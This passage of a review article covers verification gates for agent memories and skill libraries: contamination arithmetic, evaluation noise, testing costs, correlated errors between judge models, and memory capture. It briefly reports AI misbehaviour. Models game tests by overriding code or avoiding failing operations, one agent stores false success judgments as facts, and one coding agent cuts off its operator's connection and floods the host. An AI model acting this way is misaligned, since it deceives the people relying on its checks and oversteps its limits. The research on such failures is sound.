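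The paper proves that a stricter form of the gate, which replaces the measured rates with confidence limits, keeps all three true rates within bounds. The tested gate uses the measured rates, so the proof does not cover it. At the default settings of three candidates and eight transfer probes each, the margin for error in the proof's formula for *G* is greater than 1, the highest possible gain, so no lesson could pass the stricter gate.

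*Amnesia by Design, Memory By Necessity* (2026) proves that a gate with any fixed false accept rate above zero slows contamination but cannot prevent it in the long run. If 30% of candidates are wrong and the gate accepts 10% of those, each candidate has a 3% chance of adding a wrong entry. After 100 independent candidates, the chance of at least one wrong entry is 95%.

The contamination rate also depends on false rejects. If the same gate accepts half of the right candidates, about 8% of the store is wrong. If it accepts only a quarter, the figure rises to about 15%, even though the gate lets in no more wrong lessons. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) assesses write gates on both false accepts and false rejects, and examines whether asking a verifier to check more details makes valid memories harder to keep.

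### When the agent itself is unreliable

The arithmetic so far assumes the lesson caused every failed probe, but agents also fail at random. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three models on 500 software repair tasks, ten times in each of 12 configurations. One agent solved 52.9% of the tasks at least once in five attempts and 15.5% in all five, so on about 37% of the tasks it would succeed in some of the five attempts and fail in others. Setting the temperature, which controls random word choice, to zero did not remove the variation.

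Random failures can make a gate reject harmless lessons. If a lesson has no effect and the agent solves each task 95% of the time, a probe run once with the lesson and once without it has a 4.75% chance of failing only with the lesson, which makes the lesson appear harmful. One such result among the 16 falsification probes is enough for rejection, so the gate would reject the lesson about 54% of the time. Adding the 16 regression probes, where one such result also breaks the limit, raises this to 79%.

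Repeated runs reduce false rejections only if the gate also tolerates a drop in score that matches the noise. FGSE's default tolerates no drop, so even a small random drop in the average of five runs on each side can cause a rejection. The false reject rate from the falsification probes alone rises to about 96%. If the gate tolerates a drop of one run in five, the rate falls to about 25%.

Noise can also let useless lessons through the transfer test. With pass-or-fail scores, a net improvement on one of eight probes is a gain of 12.5%, above the required 3%. On tasks that the agent solves half the time, a lesson with no effect would show at least that gain by chance about 40% of the time. FGSE reduces the problem by using the same random seeds for runs with and without the lesson where the environment allows it. In a separate check, the median stored lesson had an effect in the same direction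 in over 90% of repeated runs, while many rejected lessons helped in some runs and hurt in others.

### What the tests cost

FGSE considers up to three candidates after each task. Testing a candidate on 40 probes, with and without the lesson, takes 80 agent runs, so each task can require up to 240 runs before any narrowing or repeats. Each narrowed lesson can add another 80. At the full budget, testing 380 candidates takes 30,400 runs, or about 290 for every lesson stored.

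The number of tokens that testing uses depends on the task. Bjarnason and colleagues' 60,000 runs used 25.58 billion tokens, or about 426,000 each. At that rate, 240 runs would use about 100 million tokens to decide what to keep from one software repair. Few lessons justify using that many tokens unless many later tasks will use them.

*When Should Agents Remember?* reports measured compute totals, but not the compute used per stored lesson. Its final experiments took about 555,000 model calls, 841,000 verifier calls and 175 hours, on up to 32 machines at once. Including pilots and failed variants, the project made about 890,000 model calls. In a comparison of gates with different budgets, FGSE's best settings typically used 20 to 40 verifier calls per candidate, fewer than the 80 implied by a full test with and without the lesson. Exhaustive checking took much more compute and was slightly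 safer in only a few settings.

A designer can save runs by reusing the same no-lesson runs for all candidate lessons that share probes. The gate can also stop at the first falsification failure, since one is enough to fail the test. For a lesson that fails 10% of the time, this cuts the average from 16 probes to about eight. However, stopping early leaves too few failures to show how to narrow the lesson, so it suits lessons that the agent can do without.

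*SEDM* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler test. It replays the task that produced a memory, with and without that memory, and stores it if the gain in score outweighs the extra time and tokens. On FEVER, a set of claims to check against Wikipedia, an agent using this test scored 64%, compared with 62% for a similar memory system without the test and 57% with no memory. It also used 40% fewer prompt tokens than the system without the test. On HotpotQA's multi-article questions, it scored 37%, one point below that system.

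Liu and colleagues acknowledge that replaying the source task can overstate a memory's value, because the agent has already seen that task. A stricter version uses the most similar held-out tasks and drops any memory that contains the answer to one of them. Both versions replay recorded summaries of tool results, so they do not need the original environment. But the recordings have no results for calls the agent never made, so replay suits stored facts better than lessons that change what the agent does.

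Replays can also test whether a lesson is right about the cause of a failure. When an action fails, *COUNTERMEM* (2026) generates up to four slightly edited versions of it, such as one with a different condition in a database query, and runs them from the same state. The method needs an environment that can return to an earlier state, and a fix that works there may still fail elsewhere.

### Training the agent that writes the memory

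A developer can train the model to manage its memory better instead of testing each lesson. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Memory*, trained small models to choose among seven operations, including adding, revising and deleting entries. During training, one language model scored each operation on whether it was relevant and supported by the evidence. Another scored the finished run on whether the answer followed from the evidence and the final memory agreed with it. After training, the researchers switched off both scoring models and kept only basic checks, such as whether an entry has a source.

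The training used questions from HotpotQA, but the models also improved on household chores, science experiments and other tasks. A 7-billion-parameter model averaged 41.8 across five benchmarks when trained on task outcomes alone and 48.0 with the full method. A 4-billion-parameter model's average rose from 53.6 to 59.9. The full method also rewarded efficiency and finding the facts marked as relevant in the dataset, so the gains can't be attributed to the model judges alone.

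Training took about 224,000 practice runs, roughly the number FGSE would use on 930 tasks at its full budget. The comparison is rough because the runs differ in length, but it suggests that training can be worthwhile for an agent that writes memories constantly. FGSE needs no training and works with models that developers can access only through a provider's interface.

The experiments do not show whether training prevents entrenched errors, because Sun and colleagues erased the memory after every task, which kept wrong lessons from affecting later tasks. They also warn that the trained model may inherit the judges' mistakes. *Hindsight Memory-PRM* (2026), another training method, guards against this by deleting memories and measuring the effect on later performance. After such a check, its researchers rejected one version of their scoring model and went back to an earlier one.

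Training and testing can be combined, because training reduces the share of candidate lessons that are wrong, and testing reduces the share of wrong candidates that get stored. In the example with 30% wrong candidates and a 10% false accept rate, training that halved the share of wrong candidates would lower the chance of storing a wrong lesson from 3% to 1.5% per candidate. Halving the gate's false accept rate would have the same effect, but it would require extra probes for every lesson.

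## Testing a code skill before adding it to the library

A skill stored as code can go through a stricter write gate than a lesson, because the gate can run the code without an agent. For example, a test of the script that rebuilds the test database and fills it with sample customers can generate 50 customers and count the rows, which takes seconds and no model calls. If the count is wrong, the fault is in the script or the test, whereas a lesson may fail its probe because the agent made a mistake.

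The test covers only the code, but an agent still has to choose the skill and supply the right inputs. In *SkillWeaver*, Zheng, Fatemi and colleagues (2025) gave a web agent a function for searching recipes by ingredient. When a task called for chocolate chip cookies without nuts, the agent searched for "chocolate chip, -nuts" and found nothing. A code skill therefore also needs a few agent runs to check that the agent can use it.

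A run that ends without an error shows that the code is well formed, its dependencies were present and nothing crashed on that input, but the result may still be wrong. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a review of agents that write programs for robots, laboratories and factories, cites results from a benchmark called Planetarium, in which GPT-4o turned plain-language tasks into formal planning problems. A parser could read 96.1% of the problem files and 94.4% had a solution, but only 24.8% described the task correctly.

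### The acceptance steps

The gate can start with the checks that take the least time and computing, so that only skills that pass them reach the more demanding ones. It begins with a contract, where the agent states what the skill needs and promises what it will do. For the database script, the contract might state that the script takes a number of customers, needs a running database server, returns the number of rows written and changes no other database. The gate can then test each promise. In *SkillFoundry*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) use such contracts for skills drawn from scientific software, and record each skill's scope, dependencies, inputs, outputs, sources and an example of its use.

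The gate then runs the code in a disposable environment, such as a container with a copy of the database and no real credentials, to limit the damage if something goes wrong. Li and colleagues mention a trial in which a coding agent cut off its operator's remote connection and flooded the host machine with processes. A clean environment also exposes undeclared dependencies, because a script that relied on a file from an earlier task will fail there.

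The next tests use cases that the author did not use while writing the skill. The database script might face a request for zero customers, a name with an apostrophe, or a database that already holds rows. ReSkill's developers, who built one of the robot systems in the review, found that new versions of a program kept improving on the eight room layouts used for development without improving on others. For the tasks where this happened, they began to accept a revision only if it did better on separate test layouts, and they hid the logs of the test runs from the agents that wrote the code.

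The gate also has to check the state of the environment after the run. Li and colleagues give a composite example in which a robot has to put a moka pot on a stove. The gripper closes on empty air because the program aims at the center of the pot instead of its handle. The coding agent corrects the target and runs the program again from 50 starting states, and the robot lifts the pot in most of them. But the task was to put the pot on the stove, so the check has to confirm that the pot is on the burner, upright and stable.

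A skill can also cause damage along the way and still reach the correct end state. In one test of robot policies on kitchen tasks, 38% to 56% of the successful runs broke at least one safety rule. For the database script, the gate should query the database instead of relying on the returned count, and confirm that the other databases have not changed.

Repeated runs show how reliable the skill is. If the robot succeeds from 40 of 50 starting states, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is about 67% to 89%. The runs have to differ, because a simulator with fixed random seeds reproduces the same run, which adds no evidence.

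Too few runs can make a gate useless. In one experiment in the review, an agent repeatedly revised the software around another agent, and the gate kept a revision only if it beat the current version on the same cases. With 100 runs per round, success on held-out tasks rose from 51% to 67% over 30 rounds. With five runs per round, the version it kept scored 47%, below the starting point. A gate can also be too strict. In a simulated pushing task, a conservative statistical test admitted none of 256 updates, even with 20,000 trial runs at each stage. A test that compared the old and new versions in pairs admitted 229, with no observed violations.

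### Testing a skill beside the others

The last step is to test the new skill alongside the others in the library. A skill can pass every test alone and still be retrieved in place of a better one or change something that another skill relies on. For example, two scripts that reset the test database can each work alone but erase each other's data when an agent uses both.

Performance on a task can fall as a library grows, even when each addition is tested first. In a robot system called ASPIRE, a repair enters the library only after a separate agent reproduces its success on the original task. The library is mostly written guidance, with some code. Average success on ten long tasks rose from 4.7% with an empty library to 30.5% with one built from 90 earlier tasks. But on a modified version of a task that involved turning on the stove and placing the moka pot, success fell from 68% with a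 library built from 50 tasks to 26% with the one built from 90. In another system, an agent extended a routine for a microwave to every other fixture. The change passed its own comparison with the old version, but it then led to 79 fewer successes on tasks that involved a stove. Reverting the change restored those successes.

*When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) studies this problem in a more controlled setting. Its skills are soft prompts rather than text or code. Each soft prompt is a block of 20 trained input vectors, placed before the input, that makes a fixed model perform one operation. The six main skills transform strings of digits. For example, one moves the first digit to the end, turning 26647378 into 66473782, and another swaps neighboring digits, turning that result into 66747328.

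The researchers trained each of the six skills three times on each of four models, which gave 72 trained skills. A gate that tested each one alone would have admitted 70. They then tested 27 ordered pairs on each model. When both skills went into one model call, average accuracy ranged from 0.9% to 6.4%, and every pair met the paper's criterion for interference. When the model applied the first skill in one call and the second in another, accuracy ranged from 88.2% to 100%.

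Replacing a skill with an equivalent one also caused problems. On two of the models, the researchers trained skills to work with particular partner skills, and the pairs reached median accuracies of 98.0% and 95.3%. When they replaced the partners with separately trained versions that each scored at least 90% alone, accuracy fell to 12.7% and 0.5%.

It is uncertain how far this applies to ordinary skill libraries. Code skills that pass results through return values may avoid this kind of interference because, as in the two-call condition, the first result is explicit before the second skill starts. Written skills may be more exposed. In a second experiment, on editing records, the researchers also wrote the skills as documents with a procedure and two worked examples. With the largest model, one call came within 10 points of two calls on 17 of 29 pairs, but 10 pairs still interfered.

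The paper suggests testing skills in ordered pairs and running the two skills in separate calls if the pair is untested or fails. But a library of *n* skills has *n*(*n* − 1) ordered pairs, which is 81,510 for 286 skills. A designer can reduce this number by testing a new skill only with those that the agent is likely to retrieve with it, or that use the same files, databases or accounts.

### Who wrote the tests, from Voyager to SkillFoundry

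The first systems to build skill libraries used only some of these steps. *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that explores Minecraft and saves programs that work, such as one for fighting a zombie with a sword. GPT-4 writes a program and runs it in the game. A second GPT-4 agent then uses the task and the player's state to decide whether the task succeeded, so nobody writes a test in code. If the program failed, the second agent suggests a correction. After four unsuccessful rounds, Voyager moves on to another task.

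Without this judge, the agent discovered 73% fewer distinct items. The drop doesn't measure the gate's value alone, because the judge also determined when the agent should retry a task or move on. The judge sometimes made mistakes, such as failing to recognize spider string as a sign that the player had beaten a spider.

In *Large Language Models as Tool Makers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 wrote each skill, a Python function, from three example problems, then turned three more examples into tests for it. If a test failed, GPT-4 could correct how the test called the function but not the function itself. It used error messages to correct a mistake in only two of 60 trials, so the tests served mainly to show other models how to call the function.

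The tests caught functions that were too narrow. When GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the functions, all five attempts at each of the three harder tasks failed, mostly because the functions worked only on the examples the model had started from. Three tests are still a weak filter, since a function that handles 80% of cases passes all three about half the time.

*Inducing Programmatic Skills for Agentic Tasks* (Wang, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) introduced Agent Skill Induction, which turns a web agent's own run into a test of new skills. Suppose the agent has found that two reviews on a shopping site mention "satisfied". The model writes one function to open the reviews page and another to search it, then rewrites the run to use both. It deletes the steps after the last function call, including the message with the answer "2", because otherwise the test would deliver the right answer even if both functions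 were broken. The agent then has to finish the task from that point.

The system stores the functions only if the run used at least one new function, every call to a skill changed something on the website, and a model judges the task solved. Skills passed on 15.6% of turns, while a similar method that stored untested text added skills on 31.4%. On the shopping site, success rose from 32.6% with untested text skills to 39.0% with skills that passed the test as programs before the researchers converted them to text. The paper's main results list 34.8% for untested text skills on the same site, so the gain may be closer to four points. Part of the gain may also come from writing the skills as programs, which made them shorter and more general. The test covers only the original task, as do SEDM's replays of a memory's source task.

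SkillWeaver, also from 2025, explores a website before it has any user tasks. A model proposes something to practice, attempts it and writes a function from a successful attempt. The function is then tested by running it, with inputs invented by the model if it needs any. A separately prompted model judges success from the log and a screenshot. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (2026) points out that passing these tests may show only that a function avoids immediate failure. With the resulting skills, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 22.6% to 29.8% on the simulated sites of WebArena and from 40.2% to 56.2% on 57 tasks on live websites. Zheng and colleagues did not run a version without the tests, so how much the tests contributed to these gains is unknown.

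SkillFoundry, from April 2026, has the most explicit sequence of tests. It builds skills from repositories, databases, papers and other scientific resources rather than from an agent's own runs. An execution test runs each skill under its declared contract. A test with synthetic data checks that the skill accepts every input the contract lists and gives the same output each time under the same conditions. If a skill needs a computing cluster, SkillFoundry also tests it on one. It repairs and retests any skill that fails until the skill passes or is dropped.

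The library held 286 skills from 394 resources. All the skills had passed their tests, because the system removes any skill it can't repair. Shen and colleagues describe the tests as a screening step that does not establish usefulness. Their results also show that code can run successfully and still give wrong answers. On MoSciBench, a set of scientific data problems, the agent's code ran successfully 100% of the time both with and without the skills, but its average accuracy was 66.7% with them and 61.2% without, by the scoring rule in the benchmark's code. The gains on individual datasets are small in absolute terms. For example, a rise from 53.85% to 61.54% on population genetics matches one more correct answer out of 13.

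### What removing the gate costs

None of the studies of these web, tool-making or scientific systems cleanly measured what the tests added. The robot studies that Li and colleagues review come closer. Some robot systems store any program that succeeds, while others use a model, a person or a check of the simulator's internal state to judge whether the attempt worked. Both groups judge the skill by the run just completed. Stricter systems compare the new skill with the current one from fresh starting states, or add checks of its scope, compatibility, recovery from errors and provenance.

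Two systems in the stricter group were tested with a check removed. RoboBridge accepts a new version of a skill only if it outperforms the old one from fresh starting states. Skill2Real has a Verifier, which diagnoses skills using information from inside the simulator, and a Governor, which accepts an update only if 25 further runs support it.

| System and test set | Check removed | Success with all checks | Success without it |
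|---|---|---|---|
| RoboBridge, first set | Comparison with the old version | 83% | 69% |
| RoboBridge, second set | Comparison with the old version | 94% | 63% |
| Skill2Real | Governor | 56.3% | 43.0% |
| Skill2Real | Verifier | 56.3% | 39.0% |

These losses of 13 to 31 points are the best evidence that testing skills before storing them is worth the effort. The skills controlled robots in simulation, where outcomes vary more than in most software, so testing may make less difference for ordinary scripts. RoboBridge's skills are also mainly written procedures, so Skill2Real, whose library combines code and text, is the closer comparison.

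### Weak tests and tests that can be gamed

How well this check works depends on the tests, and even a large set lets some wrong code through. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) measured the share of incorrect solutions that passed every test on a random sample of 300 programming problems. The average was 8.27% with the original tests and 2.11% after the researchers added model-written ones. If 30% of candidate skills were wrong and every correct one passed, about 3.4% of the skills added to the library would be wrong at the first rate and 0.9% at the second.

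On 134 of the 257 problems that received added tests, the tests also rejected some solutions known to be correct. The researchers later removed some problems because their tests were too strict. Adding generated tests can only reduce the number of incorrect solutions accepted, but any test with a wrong expected answer causes correct solutions to be rejected.

Many tests miss errors because they were written before the change they are supposed to check. *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (2026) compared model-written and human-written changes to open-source projects, with 212 commits inspected by hand. Some wrong changes passed the projects' full test suites, partly because fixes and new features often arrived without new tests. In some of these cases, the model had returned the code unchanged.

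Other tests run the code but check almost nothing. A test that only requires the database script to return a number will pass no matter what the script has written. *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (2026) examined 14,320 records of model-generated tests and found that 27.9% were placeholders or failed to compile or run successfully. Placeholders from a single tool made up 26.9% of these failures, and tests that expected the wrong result made up 15.6%. Coverage, the share of the code that the tests execute, doesn't reveal a wrong expectation, because a coverage tool may count the lines that ran before the test failed.

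Models can also make a test pass without fixing anything. *How well LLM-based test generation techniques perform with newer LLM versions?* (2026) reports that when generated tests failed, models sometimes added new classes that overrode the existing code instead of correcting the test. A test that passes this way does not show whether the real code works. Li and colleagues describe a similar failure in a laboratory, where GPT-4 wrote scripts for a liquid-handling robot using error messages from the manufacturer's simulator. For one long procedure, GPT-4 produced a script that ran without errors because it avoided the operations that caused them.

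Special-casing is the simplest way to game a test. If the only test asks for 50 customers, a script that always writes 50 will pass. This can happen without any intent to cheat, as with GPT-3.5's narrow functions. The risk grows when the author can see the tests and keep revising the code until it passes.

When the same agent writes a skill and the check for it, one misunderstanding can affect both. Reflexion's agents had this problem when they wrote unit tests for their own programs. In a robot experiment that Li and colleagues describe, an agent built its own detector for successful placements and adjusted it using 16 attempts. The detector then classified 699 later attempts as successes, and 91% of those classifications were wrong. The agent saved them in memory as facts. That run scored 4.6%, while two other runs with the same setup scored 15.5% and 23.6%.

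The most direct remedy is to hide the final tests from the author. *LLM Agents Making Agent Tools* (2025) did this for 15 tasks in which an agent turns a research paper's code into a tool, with a total of 124 hidden tests. OpenHands, a general coding agent running on GPT-4o, set up the software environment for eight tasks, but only three of the resulting tools passed every test. Hiding the tests works only if the author learns little about each failure, because an author who receives a detailed report after every attempt can eventually fit the code to the hidden tests as well.

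A second implementation can help find wrong tests. *CASCADE* (2026), a method for finding code that departs from its documentation, runs each generated test on the original code and on a newly generated version. If the test fails on both, CASCADE discards it as unreliable. If it fails only on the original, the original probably contradicts its documentation. If it fails only on the new version, the new version may be wrong. The method can still miss an error when the same misreading affects both the test and the new version.

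A designer can also measure the tests themselves by running them on programs known to be wrong. *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (2025) scores a test set this way:

fault coverage = wrong programs rejected by at least one test / all wrong programs tried

For the database script, the designer might write ten broken versions, including one that drops the last customer, one that leaves old rows in place and one that always writes 50. If the tests reject seven, their fault coverage is 70%, and the designer can use the three that pass to work out which tests to add. The designer can also run the tests on a few correct versions written in different ways to check whether the tests have become too strict.

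## When one model both proposes and approves a lesson

In the simplest write gate, a language model judges whether a candidate entry is right, and often the same model wrote the entry. Such a gate can do well in tests and still let through many of the writer's mistakes, because the checker is more likely than usual to be wrong about cases the writer got wrong (correlated error).

Suppose an agent writes 100 lessons, 20 of them wrong, and the check before storage accepts 72 of the 80 correct ones (90%). If the check accepts 15% of the wrong lessons, 3 are stored, and 4% of stored lessons are wrong (3 of 75). If it shares the agent's mistakes and accepts 60% of the wrong lessons, 12 are stored, and 14% of stored lessons are wrong (12 of 84).

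A gate that catches planted mistakes in testing may miss more of the agent's own mistakes in use. Designers can't detect this from the approval rate, because a worse gate approves more lessons and so makes the writer look better. The test set should therefore include mistakes that this agent made in real runs. The note about parallel tests is a good candidate, because a second call to the same model will probably misread the log in the same way as the first.

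### Asking the same model again

Asking the checker several times helps only if its mistakes vary randomly between calls. If it has a 15% chance of approving any wrong lesson, independently on each call, a majority vote over five calls approves only 2.7% of wrong lessons. If it instead approves the same 15% of wrong lessons every time and always rejects the rest, a majority vote still approves 15%, no matter how many calls are made.

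Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured how much of a model's error is of each kind. They put 529 rough-estimate questions to 15 open-weight models, about 350 times each, and measured errors in powers of ten. They split the error of each answer into three parts:

error = μ + *c* + *u*

Here μ is the model's average error over all questions, *c* is the further error common to all its answers to one question, and *u* is the part that changes from answer to answer. If *A* is the variance of *c* across questions and *B* the average variance of *u*, the mean of *N* answers has an expected squared error of

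μ² + *A* + *B*/*N*.

Averaging more answers shrinks only the last term. In the typical model, *A* made up about 91% of *A* + *B*, so thirty answers were equivalent to about 1.1 independent ones. Averaging thirty answers reduced the error by a median of 1.7%, and by 5.4% at most. If each model's answers had scattered evenly around the truth, the error would have fallen by 74% to 79%.

Debate between copies of a model did not help much either. Three rounds removed 93% of the spread in their answers but hardly changed the error they shared. The models had at most 72 billion parameters and were making numerical estimates, so the figures may not carry over to verdicts on lessons, but in both cases repetition cannot remove an error that the copies share.

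### Mistakes that different models share

Using a different model as the checker helps to the extent that its mistakes differ from those of the model proposing the lesson. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's experiment, teams that mixed five models of similar accuracy had 6.6% less error than teams that used only one of them, but no mixture improved on the most accurate model.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Pairs did so 60% of the time across 71 models on one leaderboard, where chance would give 33%, and 42% of the time across 349 models on another, where chance would give 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A Google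 model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

The team then used one model's answers as the key for marking the others. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. It underrated more accurate models, because it marked their right answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong. In a write gate, overrating produces false accepts and underrating produces false rejects. A weak, cheap model is therefore a poor check on a strong model's lessons, even if the two make different mistakes.

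Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity as

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

where chance agreement is what two unrelated models of the same accuracy would reach. They then had nine models judge written answers without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B approved 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was clearly better on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%). All nine judges favored models similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. This is a correlation, since nobody can yet make a model less similar to another without also changing its abilities. Across 130 models, the more capable ones also made more similar mistakes.

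Two more papers report that different models tend to make similar errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 typically found between human forecasters.

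Average correlations between models' errors can make a panel look safer than it is. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that 15 leading models were all wrong on 16 of 480 questions in one set and 6 of 200 in a harder one, far more often than their pairwise correlations predicted. The gap remained when the panel had only one model per provider. A designer therefore has to count the cases where three reviewers all approve a wrong lesson, rather than estimate their frequency from correlations.

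In most of these studies, models answered from what they had learned in training. A checker that can read the original evidence has a better chance of catching a mistake. Even so, FGSE, the gate that runs lessons on probe tasks, let in a larger share of harmful lessons when a model's judgment replaced its executable checks.

### ConsistencyGate: checking a fact against its source

*ConsistencyGate* (Zhang and Li, 2026) describes a gate for facts that an agent extracts from a conversation, document or tool output. If the source gives Alice's graduation year as 2012 and the agent is about to store 2015, a gate that scores novelty or usefulness would treat the two years alike, because the wrong one is as new and as relevant as the right one.

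ConsistencyGate prompts a model to rate how well the context supports a candidate fact, from 0 (contradicted) to 1 (fully supported). It calls the model *K* times, averages the scores and stores the fact if the average reaches a threshold. Zhang and Li recommend five calls and a threshold of 0.7.

They tested the gate on equal numbers of correct facts and copies with a planted error, so an agent that stored everything would have a contamination rate of 50%. Two tests, LoCoMo and MSC, used real long-running conversations. The third, MemContam, used short synthetic texts such as a recipe and a spacecraft log. The table gives the results with the model Qwen2.5-32B. Its counts are calculated from the published rates.

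| Test | Right facts stored | Wrong facts stored | Contamination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo conversations | 29 of 50 (58%) | 15 of 50 (30%) | 34.1% |
| MSC conversations | 38 of 41 (93%) | 22 of 41 (54%) | 36.7% |
| MemContam synthetic texts | all of 1,000 | about 12 of 1,000 (1%) | 1.2% |

The gate behaved very differently in the two conversation tests, which the contamination rate alone does not show. On LoCoMo it rejected 42% of the correct facts, mostly because speakers had only implied them or spread them over many turns. On MSC it kept nearly all the correct facts but also stored more than half of the wrong ones. Stronger checkers did better. With Llama-3.3-70B as the checker, contamination on LoCoMo fell to 19.0% and the gate kept 68% of the correct facts.

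The result on synthetic texts is close to the best case, and Zhang and Li treat it as an upper limit on performance. All 200 samples came from five source texts, and some of the planted errors were clauses that openly contradicted the text. Qwen2.5-32B had also generated the corpus it was checking.

Five calls took 260 to 365 milliseconds per fact, depending on the model. That is much faster than a probe that runs a whole task, but repeating the call helped little. On MemContam, with a threshold that rises as the store fills, using ten calls instead of one reduced Qwen's contamination rate only from 6.9% to 5.6%. Raising a fixed threshold from 0.3 to 0.7, with five calls at both settings, reduced it from 6.9% to 1.2%. A faster version reads the probabilities of "yes" and "no" from a single call, which takes 23 to 28 milliseconds. It matched or beat the repeated scores on the synthetic texts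 but did worse on LoCoMo, so it suits documents and tool outputs better than conversations.

A claim can also be false even when its source supports it. The log of the date-parser job seems to support the claim that parallel runs break the database connection, so a gate of this kind might well store the note. ConsistencyGate can catch a fact that the agent copied wrongly, but it cannot detect a misleading source.

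### A store that the agent writes for itself

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, studied what happens when an agent's own answers become its evidence. They invented a company and a figure for it, such as 68.91 million, so that no model could know the answer from training. The store began with ten records, of which either one or nine gave the same false figure, which differed from the true one by one digit. At each of 150 steps, the agent retrieved eight records at random, answered a question about the figure and added its answer to the store without removing any records.

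The runs tended toward one of two outcomes. In 220 runs with five models, all starting from nine false records, 39 ended with at most 31% of the store false and 173 with at least 51% false. Only eight ended in between. The first group averaged 16% false and the second 95%, so very few runs ended near the overall average of 79%.

Small differences at the start could decide the outcome. In two runs of Gemma 3 27B, each with its own invented company, the agent's first search returned seven false records and one true one. In one run it answered with the true figure, and the store ended 6.9% false. In the other it repeated the false figure, and the store ended 99.4% false, the highest share possible with one true record left from the start. Among newer and larger models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 ended with a mostly false store in all 20 of its runs and GPT-4o in 14 of 20, though both models have since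 been superseded. Even when only one of the first ten records was false, Gemma's store still ended mostly false in 10 of 20 runs.

Chen and colleagues then added a gate that stored an answer only if it agreed with the majority of the retrieved records. With one false record at the start, the gate helped or made no difference in each of the five models. With nine false records, it never helped. In a repeat with three models, the average final share of false records was 73%, 75% and 93% without the gate, and 99.4% in all three with it.

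The starting conditions make this result almost inevitable. If nine of ten records are false, any eight of them include at most one true record, so the gate rejects every true answer. The store then never gains a second true record, and its majority stays false. If only one of the ten records starts out false, the gate rejects every false answer for the same reason. A majority gate thus preserves whichever side is ahead, even a false one that a model without the gate would sometimes have overcome.

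Labeling each record with its origin did not reliably stop agents from copying false records. Chen and colleagues had predicted that it would reduce copying, but the chance of copying fell from 80% to 22% in one model and rose from 31% to 58% in another. Labels had a consistent effect only when they tracked which records were true. Scrambled labels, which had the same wording but carried no information, left the store more contaminated than the midpoint between labels that matched the truth and labels that contradicted it. An agent's own notes are sometimes right and sometimes wrong, so the label "written by the agent" is a poor guide to truth unless something else has checked the notes.

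The most useful result for a designer is that verified records did more to keep the store accurate when they arrived early. The researchers replaced 15 of the 150 answers with verified true records and varied only when these arrived. The store ended up mostly false in 20% of runs when they came first, 33% when they were spread out and 40% when they came last, compared with 47% with no verified records. Each figure comes from only 15 runs, but the order was the same in all five models. The order also held in a later experiment with 45 verified records and 220 runs per schedule.

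Part of the explanation is that one true record lowers the false share more in a small store than in a large one. Adding a true record to a store of *n* records multiplies the false share by *n*/(*n* + 1). If nine of ten records are false, one true record lowers the share from 90% to 82%. If 144 of 160 are false, it lowers the share from 90% to only 89.4%. The agent also has more steps left in which to retrieve and repeat an early record. A limited number of tests or human checks therefore does more good on the first few entries about a new topic than in a late cleanup.

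The loop is much simpler than a working agent, with one topic, one question and no tool that could contradict the store. Models were also somewhat more resistant to falsehoods about real facts. On 36 questions about capital cities, when every retrieved record contained the same falsehood, models repeated it 71% of the time for the facts they knew least and 41% for those they knew best. For the invented company, the rate was 100%. A project's conventions are closer to the invented company than to a capital city, because no model knows them from training.

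The retrieval rule matters even more. Chen and colleagues replaced random retrieval with a similarity search, which most real stores use. They ran three models but excluded one from the results because the experiment reached its spending limit before that model's runs were complete. When one record in ten was false at the start, the share of runs that ended with mostly false records fell from 53% under random retrieval to 3% under similarity search. When nine in ten were false, the share rose to 100%. The search kept returning the same records at every step, so stores that began mostly true or mostly false stayed that way. The capture rates under random retrieval are therefore not forecasts for deployed agents, and a different search might also change the results for the timing of verified records.

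### What each gate uses as its reference

ConsistencyGate reduced contamination in every test, while the majority gate made a bad memory store worse. These results are compatible because the gates checked candidates against different material. On MemContam, ConsistencyGate compared each candidate fact with its source text. In the conversation tests, it searched the agent's memory for supporting context, but Zhang and Li had already placed the correct facts there by hand. The majority gate compared candidates with records the agent had written itself, most of which were false.

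Nobody plants the right answers in a deployed agent's memory, so the results on LoCoMo and MSC are weak evidence about a store whose records are already wrong. ConsistencyGate would probably reject true corrections too if its only context came from such a store, but neither paper tested this. Chen and colleagues' gate is also much cruder, since it only counts matching records.

If the coding agent searched its memory, it would find two notes recommending one-at-a-time test runs. A third note recommending the same thing would fit with them, while a correct note about the slow database would seem out of place. The gate should instead receive the database log, which shows when the server started and when the connections failed. If a candidate contradicts existing entries, that is a reason to check the original evidence for both sides, and the number of entries on each side should not decide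 the outcome.

### Separate executors, distiller and reviewers

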